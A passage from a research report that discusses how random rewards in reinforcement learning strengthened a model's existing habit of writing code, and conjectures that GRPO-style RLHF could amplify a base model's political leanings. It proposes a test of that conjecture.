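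*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, considers the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also concludes that the studies agree that a strong prior in the starting model can outweigh the effect expected from the reward.

### From reasoning to preferences

Qwen's habit of writing code is a preference in this report's sense, though accuracy on arithmetic is not. Random rewards strengthened the habit even though they favoured no kind of answer. This is a direct counterexample to the strong claim, because it shows that a preference can grow during reinforcement learning without being rewarded more than the alternatives.

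The experiments with random rewards don't show that RLHF often strengthens a base model's existing leanings. A reward model's scores are far from random on most prompts, and a KL penalty keeps the assistant closer to its starting point than in experiments without one. RLHF would most resemble these experiments on a subject about which the reward model has learned almost nothing from the comparisons. GRPO divides the differences in score within each group by their standard deviation, so tiny, largely arbitrary differences can affect training as much as large, meaningful ones. An assistant trained this way might become more extreme in whatever direction its base model already leaned, even though no judge preferred that direction. None of these experiments measured stances, so this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving several base models the same random rewards for answers to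 political questions and checking whether each model's existing stance becomes stronger.
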